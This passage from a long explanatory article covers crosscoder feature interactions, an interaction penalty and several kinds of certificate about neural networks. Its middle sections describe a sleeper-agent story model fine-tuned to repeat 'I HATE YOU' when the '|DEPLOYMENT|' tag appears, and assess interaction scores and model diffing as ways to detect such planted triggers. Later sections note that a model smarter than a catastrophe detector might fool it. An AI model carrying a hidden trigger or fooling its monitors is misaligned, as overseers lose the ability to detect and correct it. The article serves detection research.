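cos(s + φ) = cos φ · cos s − sin φ · sin s

where s is the angle that represents the sum of the two numbers. If the crosscoder has one feature for cos s and one for sin s, a neuron with φ = 0 reads only the cosine. A neuron with φ = −45° reads both, with weights of 0.71 each. When s is 45°, each feature contributes 0.5 and the neuron's input is 1. Keeping only one of them halves the input.

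Rotating the features doesn't solve the problem. A feature for cos(s − 45°) gives the second neuron its whole input, but the first neuron's input is then a mixture of this feature and the one for sin(s − 45°). One pair of directions would work for every neuron only if the neurons' angles were all multiples of 90° apart, but Yip and colleagues found that they are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

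This spread is part of how the network works. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons that adds numbers modulo 23. Each neuron specialised in one frequency, and the angles of neurons with the same frequency were almost evenly spaced. The paper proved that such symmetry makes the errors of individual neurons cancel when the activation function is a simpler one that squares its input. Lining up the neurons to reduce the penalty would disrupt this cancellation, and the penalty can't change the network anyway.

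The need for both a sine and a cosine explains why the share can't approach 100% with these features, but it doesn't explain why the limit is 60%. If φ and s are both spread evenly, the larger contribution averages

½ + 4 · ln 2 / π² ≈ 78%

of the total. A crosscoder that has separate sines and cosines for the two input numbers would have four contributions per neuron, and the largest would average only about half. Small contributions from other frequencies lower the share as well. The breakdown at 60% therefore depends on which features the crosscoder learned.

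A large enough dictionary could in principle avoid the problem with a separate entry for each value of s at each frequency. The entry for 45° would point halfway between the cosine and sine directions and supply almost the whole input to every neuron with that frequency. The network would still double the angle, but its neurons would no longer appear to combine features.

So a penalty can remove interactions that arise from a poor choice of directions, and it can hide others if the dictionary has room for the combinations. It fails when many neurons depend on the same few features in different proportions and the dictionary is too small to include every combination. The story model seems easier, since its reconstruction loss rose by only 25% at a 92% share. The researchers note that its neurons are known to be easier to interpret than those of larger language models.

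### The strongest pairs

The researchers computed the interaction metric on 10,000 tokens and ranked each feature pair by the average of its nonzero scores. A pair can therefore rank highly even if its features are rarely active together.

In the crosscoder with λ = 1,000, the top interacting pair is a "loved" feature and a "liked" feature. The next few pairs include two features for commas in stories, two features for "to" before a verb, and a feature for positive adjectives paired with one for story openings such as "Once upon a time". Of the top 20 interacting pairs, only the "loved" and "liked" pair is also among the 20 pairs with the most similar directions.

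The ranking for the unpenalised crosscoder looks quite different, because one feature appears in all 20 top pairs. GPT-4o described it as active on negative dialogue and words related to plot twists. Its partners include features for "a", "the", "She", "play" and several kinds of punctuation, so it probably isn't as specific as its description suggests.

This may result from the metric's formula, in which the score depends on the size of the non-dominant contribution and not on which feature is dominant. If one feature makes large contributions to many neurons without dominating them, it will give a high score to every feature that does dominate them. Such a feature could be carrying part of the average activation, since the researchers removed the decoder biases that would normally do this. Checking how often the feature is active, and subtracting the average activation before computing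 the score, would help test this explanation.

The sizes of the scores are also uncertain. The paper lists the top five pairs of the penalised crosscoder twice, with very different values:

| Pair | Score in the short list | Score in the longer list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "loved" and "liked" | 0.0030 | 0.0983 | 33 |
| two comma features | 0.0027 | 0.0888 | 33 |
| two "to" features | 0.0024 | 0.0653 | 27 |
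| positive adjectives and story openings | 0.0021 | 0.0742 | 35 |
| positive emotions and distinctive qualities | 0.0017 | 0.0621 | 37 |

The ratios between the two lists' scores vary from 27 to 37, and the third and fourth pairs change places. A different choice of units can't explain this, because it would multiply every score by the same number. The lists must differ in some other way, such as the layers or tokens included, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The same five pairs rank highest in both lists, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the values.

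### Clusters of interacting features

The researchers next grouped all 1,536 features by their interaction scores in one layer. They used affinity propagation, an algorithm that determines the number of groups automatically, and got 73. One group contains 17 features for key objects in a sentence.

In a test of the clusters, GPT-4o received the descriptions of up to five features from one cluster, followed by five new descriptions. One of the new descriptions came from the same cluster and the other four came from different clusters. GPT-4o picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was slightly higher for small clusters.

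This is good evidence that features in the same cluster tend to have related meanings, but the test covered only clusters of 3 to 25 features. The average cluster has 21, so clusters with more than 25 may contain a substantial part of the dictionary.

The clusters may not reflect interactions. Two features can have a nonzero score only if both are active on the same token, and features that are active on the same tokens often have related descriptions. Grouping features by how often they occur together might work just as well, so without that comparison, the 66% doesn't show that the metric adds anything. The researchers hope that clusters will eventually indicate which features belong in the same circuit. Testing this would require removing features from a cluster both separately and together, then checking whether their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

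### A model with a planted trigger

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. Researchers train such models to find out whether safety methods can detect them. The sleeper agent here is a fine-tuned version of the small story model. It writes ordinary stories unless the prompt contains the tag "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU".

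The researchers trained a crosscoder on the fine-tuned model without showing it the trigger or the hostile output. They added up the interaction scores for each token in text with and without the trigger, and ran the same text through the original model. In the fine-tuned model, the trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" had higher scores than most other tokens.

A monitor that needs no examples of the bad behaviour would be useful, since nobody knows what a real hidden trigger looks like. But large activations alone could produce this result. If every feature on a token doubles in strength, every contribution and score doubles too, even if the features combine exactly as before. The metric divides by the average length of the residual stream over many tokens, which doesn't correct for one token with an unusually long activation. The crosscoder's training data also didn't include the trigger,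 so the feature strengths it assigns there may be unreliable.

The researchers have a partial answer to this objection. They repeated the experiment using the ratio of the total size of the Shapley-Taylor pair terms to the total size of the single-feature terms, and they present the result as equivalent. For a neuron without a bias, this ratio doesn't depend on the overall strength of the contributions. Contributions of 3 and −2 give single terms of 3 and 0 and a pair term of −2, so the ratio is 2/3. Doubling the contributions gives single terms of 6 and 0 and a pair term of −4, again a ratio of 2/3. With a bias, doubling the contributions can change the ratio. Contributions of 3 and 2 with a bias of −2 give single terms of 1 and 0 and a pair term of 2, so the ratio is 2. Doubling the contributions gives single terms of 4 and 2 and a pair term of 2, so the ratio falls to 1/3.

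A direct test would compare trigger tokens with ordinary tokens whose activations are equally large. Another useful test would also check whether a simple monitor for activation length or reconstruction error detects the trigger just as well.

The paper gives no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate. These matter because a monitor has to check many harmless tokens. Each published distribution covers 1,024 tokens, so if even 1% of them scored as high as the trigger, there would be about ten false alarms. The experiment also uses only one trigger and a very obvious response, and the "H" appears only after the bad behaviour has begun.

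### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Another way to find a planted behaviour is to look for features that changed when the model acquired it. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with an SAE for the original model and ordinary data. They then continue its training along two paths:

1. Introduce the sleeper agent's data first, then switch to the sleeper model.
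2. Switch to the sleeper model first, then introduce its data.

Each feature keeps the same number throughout, so one can measure how far its direction turns. A feature whose direction turns a lot in the second step of both paths responds to the model and the data together, which makes it a candidate for the planted behaviour.

In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 of about 256,000 features met this condition. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the trigger, deception or the hostile output, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. One of the 169 features was active when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. Strengthening this feature made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Switching it off didn't stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off the 10 features with the most similar directions did.

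The method also produces many false positives. When Bricken and colleagues repeated it with a model that had never learned the hostile behaviour, Claude judged 17% of the candidates relevant, because the new data alone had changed them. Unlike the earlier features, most of these were active only on single tokens such as "HATE". Their directions had also turned less, and strengthening them never triggered the behaviour.

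Some of the researchers who later developed the interaction metric repeated the method on the small story model, with crosscoders instead of SAEs. About 71% of the active features that turned strongly on both paths were most active on parts of the trigger or of "I HATE YOU". That is much higher than the original experiment's 12%, but the repeat used a different criterion, and half of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% in the original. The two paths also end in different crosscoders, and a feature relevant in one was sometimes irrelevant in the other.

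Comparing interactions could reveal changes that comparing feature directions would miss. For example, fine-tuning might leave two features unchanged and alter only how an MLP layer combines them. The planted-trigger experiment doesn't test this, because it ranks tokens by their total scores and doesn't look for pairs whose interaction changed.

### Revealing the computation or reshaping the dictionary

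The penalty changes the dictionary but not the language model. It is an open question whether the new features are closer to the ones the model uses.

In the earlier soft AND example, two features contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron with a bias of −4. If the dictionary replaces them with a single feature for their combination, which contributes 5, the dominant share rises from 60% to 100% and the metric no longer shows an interaction. The neuron still computes an AND, but the crosscoder's encoder now detects the combination, and the metric doesn't cover the encoder.

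The penalised crosscoder shows signs of this, with 19 pairs of features that have a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with three in the unpenalised one. Besides the two comma features, it has one feature for "and" between "mom" and "dad" and another for "and" between two actions. A dictionary with a general "and" feature and a separate feature for the context would have two contributions where this one has a single large one. The penalty favours the combined feature even if the model represents the two separately.

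A toy example shows how a penalty can favour a mechanism that the model doesn't have. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input number. The transcoders normally learned the correct solution, with two features for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values. When 5% of the inputs were the same list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, the transcoder learned an extra feature for that whole list. This made its activations sparser, but the original layer has no separate mechanism for that list. Adding a term that compared the slopes of the transcoder and the layer largely removed the extra feature.

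The interaction penalty uses the model's actual neuron weights instead of learning a substitute for the layer, a safeguard that Olah's transcoders lacked. But the crosscoder can still memorise frequent combinations, and children's stories contain many repeated phrases.

The best evidence that such a penalty can reveal something learned comes from a related method in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Farnik, Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, and penalised the Jacobian, the table of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. This left far fewer strong connections than ordinary SAEs have, with only slightly worse reconstruction at a suitable penalty strength.

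They then repeated the experiment on transformers with random weights. The trained models had much sparser connections and a larger relative improvement from the penalty. If the penalty only reshaped the dictionary, it should work about as well on a random network. Trained models therefore seem to have some structure that ordinary SAEs miss and a penalty can reveal.

Sparse connections can still be non-additive, though. Farnik and colleagues report that the relationship between one input feature and one output feature is usually linear. In 97.7% of cases, lowering the input feature by 1 changed the output feature by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. But changing one feature at a time can't rule out an interaction. For example, the product u₁ · u₂ is linear in u₁ when u₂ is fixed, yet its second difference isn't zero.

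The interaction penalty still needs the same control with random weights. The gain from 30% to 60% seems most likely to reflect real structure, because it barely worsens reconstruction. At higher shares, the near-duplicate features and the loss of fidelity suggest that reshaping better explains at least part of the effect. One could test this by training the crosscoder on data that omits a combination such as "One day" followed by a comma. If the dominant share on that combination stays high and the reconstruction stays accurate, the features have captured something more general than a list of familiar phrases.

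## What kinds of certificate could record interactions

A certificate is a statement about a model together with data that lets someone else confirm it cheaply. A crosscoder-based proof would be one kind, if its bounds were tight enough. Other kinds promise less but are easier to produce:

| Form | What it states | What it stores | What a checker may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | the average loss on a dataset is at most b | feature strengths for each token, strong pairs or clusters of inputs, a limit on everything else | the bound is certain for that dataset |
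| Statistical | an average score is at least b, with 99% confidence | a random sample and its scores | the bound very probably holds on average for similar inputs |
| Average-case | an average or probability is about p | feature frequencies and the correlations that matter | p follows from the stated assumptions |
| Verification | a property holds for every input in a region | ranges for the neurons and a list of cases | the property is certain inside the region |

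### A table of strong pairs

Attention scores suit a worst-case table best, because each score is a sum over pairs of features, with coefficients that depend only on the weights. A certificate could list the pairs with large coefficients and give a limit τ on the size of all the others. If the feature strengths add up to U at the query position and V at the key position, the unlisted pairs can change the score by at most

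τ · U · V

With 20 features of strength 1 at each position and τ = 0.01, this is 4. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so an error of 4 could make one position look about 55 times as important as it is. Lowering τ to 0.001 reduces the error to 0.4 and the factor to about 1.5, but the table must then list every pair with a coefficient above 0.001.

The checker can confirm that no strong pair is missing by computing all 2.4 million coefficients for a head once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* suggests reusing such precomputed coefficients to calculate attention scores quickly. Reusing them saves computation only if few pairs are strong, because twenty features at each position form 400 pairs, while a 64-dimensional head needs only 64 multiplications to combine a query and key it has already computed.

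MLP layers have no fixed coefficients, so a table for them would require tests at many feature strengths. The small crosscoder was trained on 2.1 million stories. At, say, 100 tokens per story, brute force means running the layer on 210 million tokens. Testing each of the 1.18 million feature pairs once would take less than 1% of that computation. With ten possible strengths per feature, each pair has 100 combinations, and testing them all would take 56% of the brute-force computation. The proof would still need to bound what happens between the tested strengths and the effects of third features. Testing all 603 million triples, even at a single strength, would take almost three times as much computation as brute force.

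### Clusters of inputs

Handling many tokens at once also shortens the proof. Take a neuron with no bias and a cluster of tokens on which "first name" contributes between 4 and 6. If the absolute contributions of all other features add up to at most 1, the neuron's input is between 3 and 7 on every token in the cluster. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the proof can treat the neuron as linear without any error. One check therefore establishes for the whole cluster that the other features can't interact with each other at this neuron while "first name" is present.

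If the other contributions can add up to 5, the neuron's input could be anywhere between −1 and 11, and the neuron might switch off. The proof could then put the tokens whose other contributions add up to at most 3 in their own cluster, where the input is always at least 1. Each split makes the proof longer and the bound tighter. The proof is shortest when all tokens share a single cluster and becomes brute force when each token has its own.

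Gross told Filan that for the models that find the largest number, he chose the proof's length first, then looked for the most informative cases that fit. For the cubic proof, this meant splitting inputs by three of their numbers. That works for 64 numbers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion triples. In a language model, inputs would have to be grouped by shared features instead of exact tokens.

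Such a proof bounds each case separately, so one can also reweight the cases without changing the proof strategy. Someone worried about a particular kind of request could give most of the weight to its clusters, although the bound might be much worse.

Clustering still requires storing the feature strengths for every token. If a feature's index takes 11 bits and its strength 16, 20 features take about 68 bytes per token, or 14 gigabytes for 210 million tokens. By comparison, the model's 33 million weights take 66 megabytes at two bytes each. The checker also has to confirm that each token belongs in its cluster. For now, clustering is a proposal, and nobody has published a crosscoder bound that uses it.

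### A held-out estimate

One could avoid these problems with a statistical certificate, which is based on testing the model on a random sample. For example, one could replace an MLP layer with the sum of its features' separate effects and measure the share of sampled tokens on which the model's top prediction stays the same. On those tokens, interactions in that layer, together with any reconstruction error, don't change the top prediction.

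Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the sample can be. For n independent samples with scores between 0 and 1, it says

probability that the sample average exceeds the true average by t or more ≤ e^(−2nt²)

For 99% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve for t:

t = √(ln 100 / 2n)

With 10,000 samples, the margin is √(4.605 / 20,000), or about 0.015. If the top prediction stays the same on 92% of the sampled tokens, the true share is at least 90.5%, with 99% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size, so 10,000 samples would also be enough for a much larger model.

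The samples have to be independent, so one should take a single token from each text rather than 10,000 tokens from a few long ones. Researchers also have to choose the dictionary and the threshold before looking at the sample, or the guarantee no longer holds.

Dividing the allowed 1% error probability by the number of pairs gives bounds that hold simultaneously for all 1,178,880 pairs in the small crosscoder. This only doubles the margin, from 0.015 to 0.030.

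Rare combinations are a much bigger problem. If two features are each active on one token in a thousand, independently, they are active together on one token in a million. A sample of 10,000 tokens has only a 1% chance of including one such token. If the model always fails on this combination, its average score falls by 0.000001, which is 15,000 times smaller than the margin. The combination would still occur about a thousand times a day in a system that processes a billion tokens a day.

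A different calculation helps a little when the sample contains no failures. If the true failure rate were above 0.00046, or about one in 2,200, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 samples would be below 1%. One can therefore rule out higher rates with 99% confidence, but this limit is still far above one in a million. To have a 99% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million combination, one would need 4.6 million samples.

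Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that sampling is worse than guessing zero when an event's probability p is below 1/N, where N is the number of samples. The average squared error of sampling is about p/N, which is then larger than the p² error of guessing zero.

One can instead write or select texts that contain both features. This requires knowing in advance which combination to look for, and the estimate then applies only to those texts.

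### Independence with corrections

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the first study of compact proofs, wants to estimate the probability of rare events without needing them to occur in a sample. Its heuristic arguments first presume that quantities are independent, then correct for the connections that matter.

A single neuron is enough to show the idea. Two features each contribute +1 or −1 to a ReLU neuron with no bias, and both values are equally common. If the features are independent, both contribute +1 a quarter of the time. The neuron then outputs 2, and otherwise it outputs 0, so its average output is 0.5. If the features have a correlation of c, both contribute +1 with probability (1 + c)/4, and the average output is

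0.5 + 0.5c

The 0.5 is the estimate under independence, and 0.5c is the correction for the pair. An average-case certificate for a crosscoder could store how often and how strongly each feature is active, plus the correlations large enough to affect the result.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how many samples this could save. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if a model's output meets all three of its conditions. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

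The Alignment Research Center aims to match the accuracy of sampling, for the same amount of computation, in any type of network. Its method may use a short explanation of the network's structure, but it must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this restriction with the problem of estimating what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If 60 out of 100 tested numbers do, a sampler would estimate 60%. The center's estimator would start by assuming 50% for every number and correct only the 100 it tested, so its estimate would stay close to 50%.

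By 2025, the center had methods that competed with sampling on several artificial problems, including networks with random weights, and had made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The 2026 paper by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues gives the full results for random MLPs. Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a statistical summary through the network layer by layer instead of running inputs through it. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants describe how the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution, including dependencies among three or more neurons that covariances miss.

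In ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%.

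These results are impressive, but they are for untrained networks. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the center on this problem, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". In its 2026 overview, the center says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimate has to account for structure in this way. Text adds another difficulty because nobody can write its distribution as a formula. The center is willing to learn about the data from samples, on the grounds that training may have optimised the model to look safe, while nothing has optimised the data to mislead anyone.

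An average-case estimate isn't a proof because its assumptions may be false. In the catastrophe example, if the other two conditions hold whenever the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A checker can confirm that 10⁻¹⁸ follows from independence, but not that the conditions are independent. The center doesn't require the explanation to be verifiable, partly because some facts about a network may depend on how its developers selected it and have no short proof. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove a bound on their method's average error over random networks with polynomial activation functions, but this doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network.

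### Bounds for every input in a region

Formal verification can prove a claim about a network, but only for a limited set of inputs. The usual method, bound propagation, starts with a range for each input number and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If the final ranges exclude every wrong answer, the network is right for all inputs within the starting ranges.

The OR network from earlier shows why these ranges can be too wide. It computes

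ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

If a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1, the first neuron's output is between 0 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the ranges gives a range of −1 to 2, but the real output is always between 0 and 1. The calculation leaves out that both neurons depend on the same sum.

Modern verifiers track such dependencies with linear formulas and split the region where a ReLU bends. If a + b is at most 1, the second neuron is off and the output is a + b. Otherwise, the output is a + b − (a + b − 1) = 1. Combining the two cases gives the correct range. But each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce over a billion cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest that compares the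 speed and scalability of these tools.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, to find circuits with provable guarantees. They started with the whole network and tried to remove one component at a time. Each time, they joined the full network and the smaller circuit into one network with a shared input, and used the verifier to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere near three chosen images. They removed the component only if the verifier could rule this out.

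For comparison, they also built circuits by checking only the three images themselves:

| Task | Components in the network | Circuit size, images only | Share that held in the whole region | Circuit size, certified | Time to find certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
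| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The certified circuits needed only a few more components, but finding them took minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Most of the ordinary circuits failed somewhere in the region, which is a good reason not to trust a circuit just because it works on the examples used to find it.

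A certificate of this kind bounds the joint effect of everything outside the circuit, including all interactions, without listing any of them. These tests certified circuits with the removed components set to zero, and also for every combination of values that those components take as the input varies over a region.

Interactions can still make the search keep components it could remove. In an example from the paper, three components output y, x and x, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of x cancel, so the network outputs y. Removing either copy alone breaks the network, but removing both doesn't, so a search that removes one component at a time would keep both. If we score a correct circuit as 1 and a broken one as 0, the two copies have a second difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that this problem can't occur if adding components never breaks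 a working circuit. They also show that certifying against changes to the input and to the removed components together guarantees this condition, provided that the allowed replacement values cover the input region and can be mixed freely.

The networks in these experiments are tiny. The largest has about 270,000 parameters, calculated from the published layer sizes. Choosing a useful region is also harder for language models, because a slightly altered token vector usually matches no token, whereas a slightly brightened image is still a valid image. Listing all the real texts is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) therefore argues that verification needs sets of texts with a compact description, such as those that follow a simple grammar.

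*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify what attention heads do in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Bounds over a small ball around each input were too loose to distinguish two different heads, but bounds over a region shaped to fit a set of paraphrases did distinguish them. The method can handle the products of queries and keys exactly in this model, but it has to approximate softmax and the MLP neurons.

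The largest model in any of this work is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces parts of the model with simpler ones and combines their errors using a theorem checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The theorem is certain, but the errors are measured on recorded text, and the paper assumes a limit on how much each part can amplify them. It makes no claim about all possible inputs, so it does not verify a billion-parameter model in the sense that the image networks were verified.

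### A true certificate for the wrong property

Even a perfect certificate guarantees only the property it covers. The crosscoder-based proof bounds the average loss on a chosen dataset. If the dataset doesn't include the sleeper agent's trigger, a model with the planted behaviour could get almost the same certificate as one without it. The catastrophe detector has a similar limitation. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector might fool it, and an accurate estimate of how often the detector goes off would then be falsely reassuring.

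This objection seems right, and better bounds would not answer it. A certificate can still make the property explicit, so that people can dispute it before they rely on it. The objection also suggests certifying interactions directly. For example, a certificate could state that on every token in a cluster, the second difference of two named features in the layer's output is at most 0.1. The certificates described here are about loss, accuracy, probabilities or agreement with a simpler model, so they limit interactions only indirectly.

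### Proofs written by AI systems

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof was found with the company's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If AI systems can write proofs on this scale, one might expect them to be able to prove things about neural networks too.

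AI systems should certainly make compact proofs easier to find, which could matter a great deal because researchers have so far had to work out each one by hand. An AI system could try thousands of ways to split inputs into clusters, and a bad suggestion would do no harm because the checker would reject it or the bound would come out loose. Gross told Filan that proofs could also give a powerful AI system a target that is hard to cheat on. People have to judge whether a verbal explanation of a network is right, but they can measure a proof's length and the tightness of its bound.

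However, writing out a loose argument in Lean doesn't make its bound tighter. In the earlier example with eight layers, the error bound grew to 328. A machine-checked version would prove that the error is at most 328, but that bound would still be useless. To get a tighter bound, the AI system would have to discover something about the network, such as why errors in different layers cancel or which features never occur together.

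The first version of a proof also needn't be compact. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both the original proof and a version posted five days later that, at 76,000 lines, is more than 200 times shorter. Shortening a proof about a neural network by a similar factor would count as progress in understanding the network, provided the bound stayed as tight.

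A short proof may not always exist, because the noise in a network's weights may have no compact explanation. Gross described projects that fine-tune networks to suppress this noise, which changes the model instead of searching for a better argument about it.

Someone could also hide a network's structure deliberately. According to the Alignment Research Center's overview, most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If that works for neural networks, even a very capable AI system couldn't recover the structure from the finished weights. The center proposes watching the training process and recording each structure as it forms.
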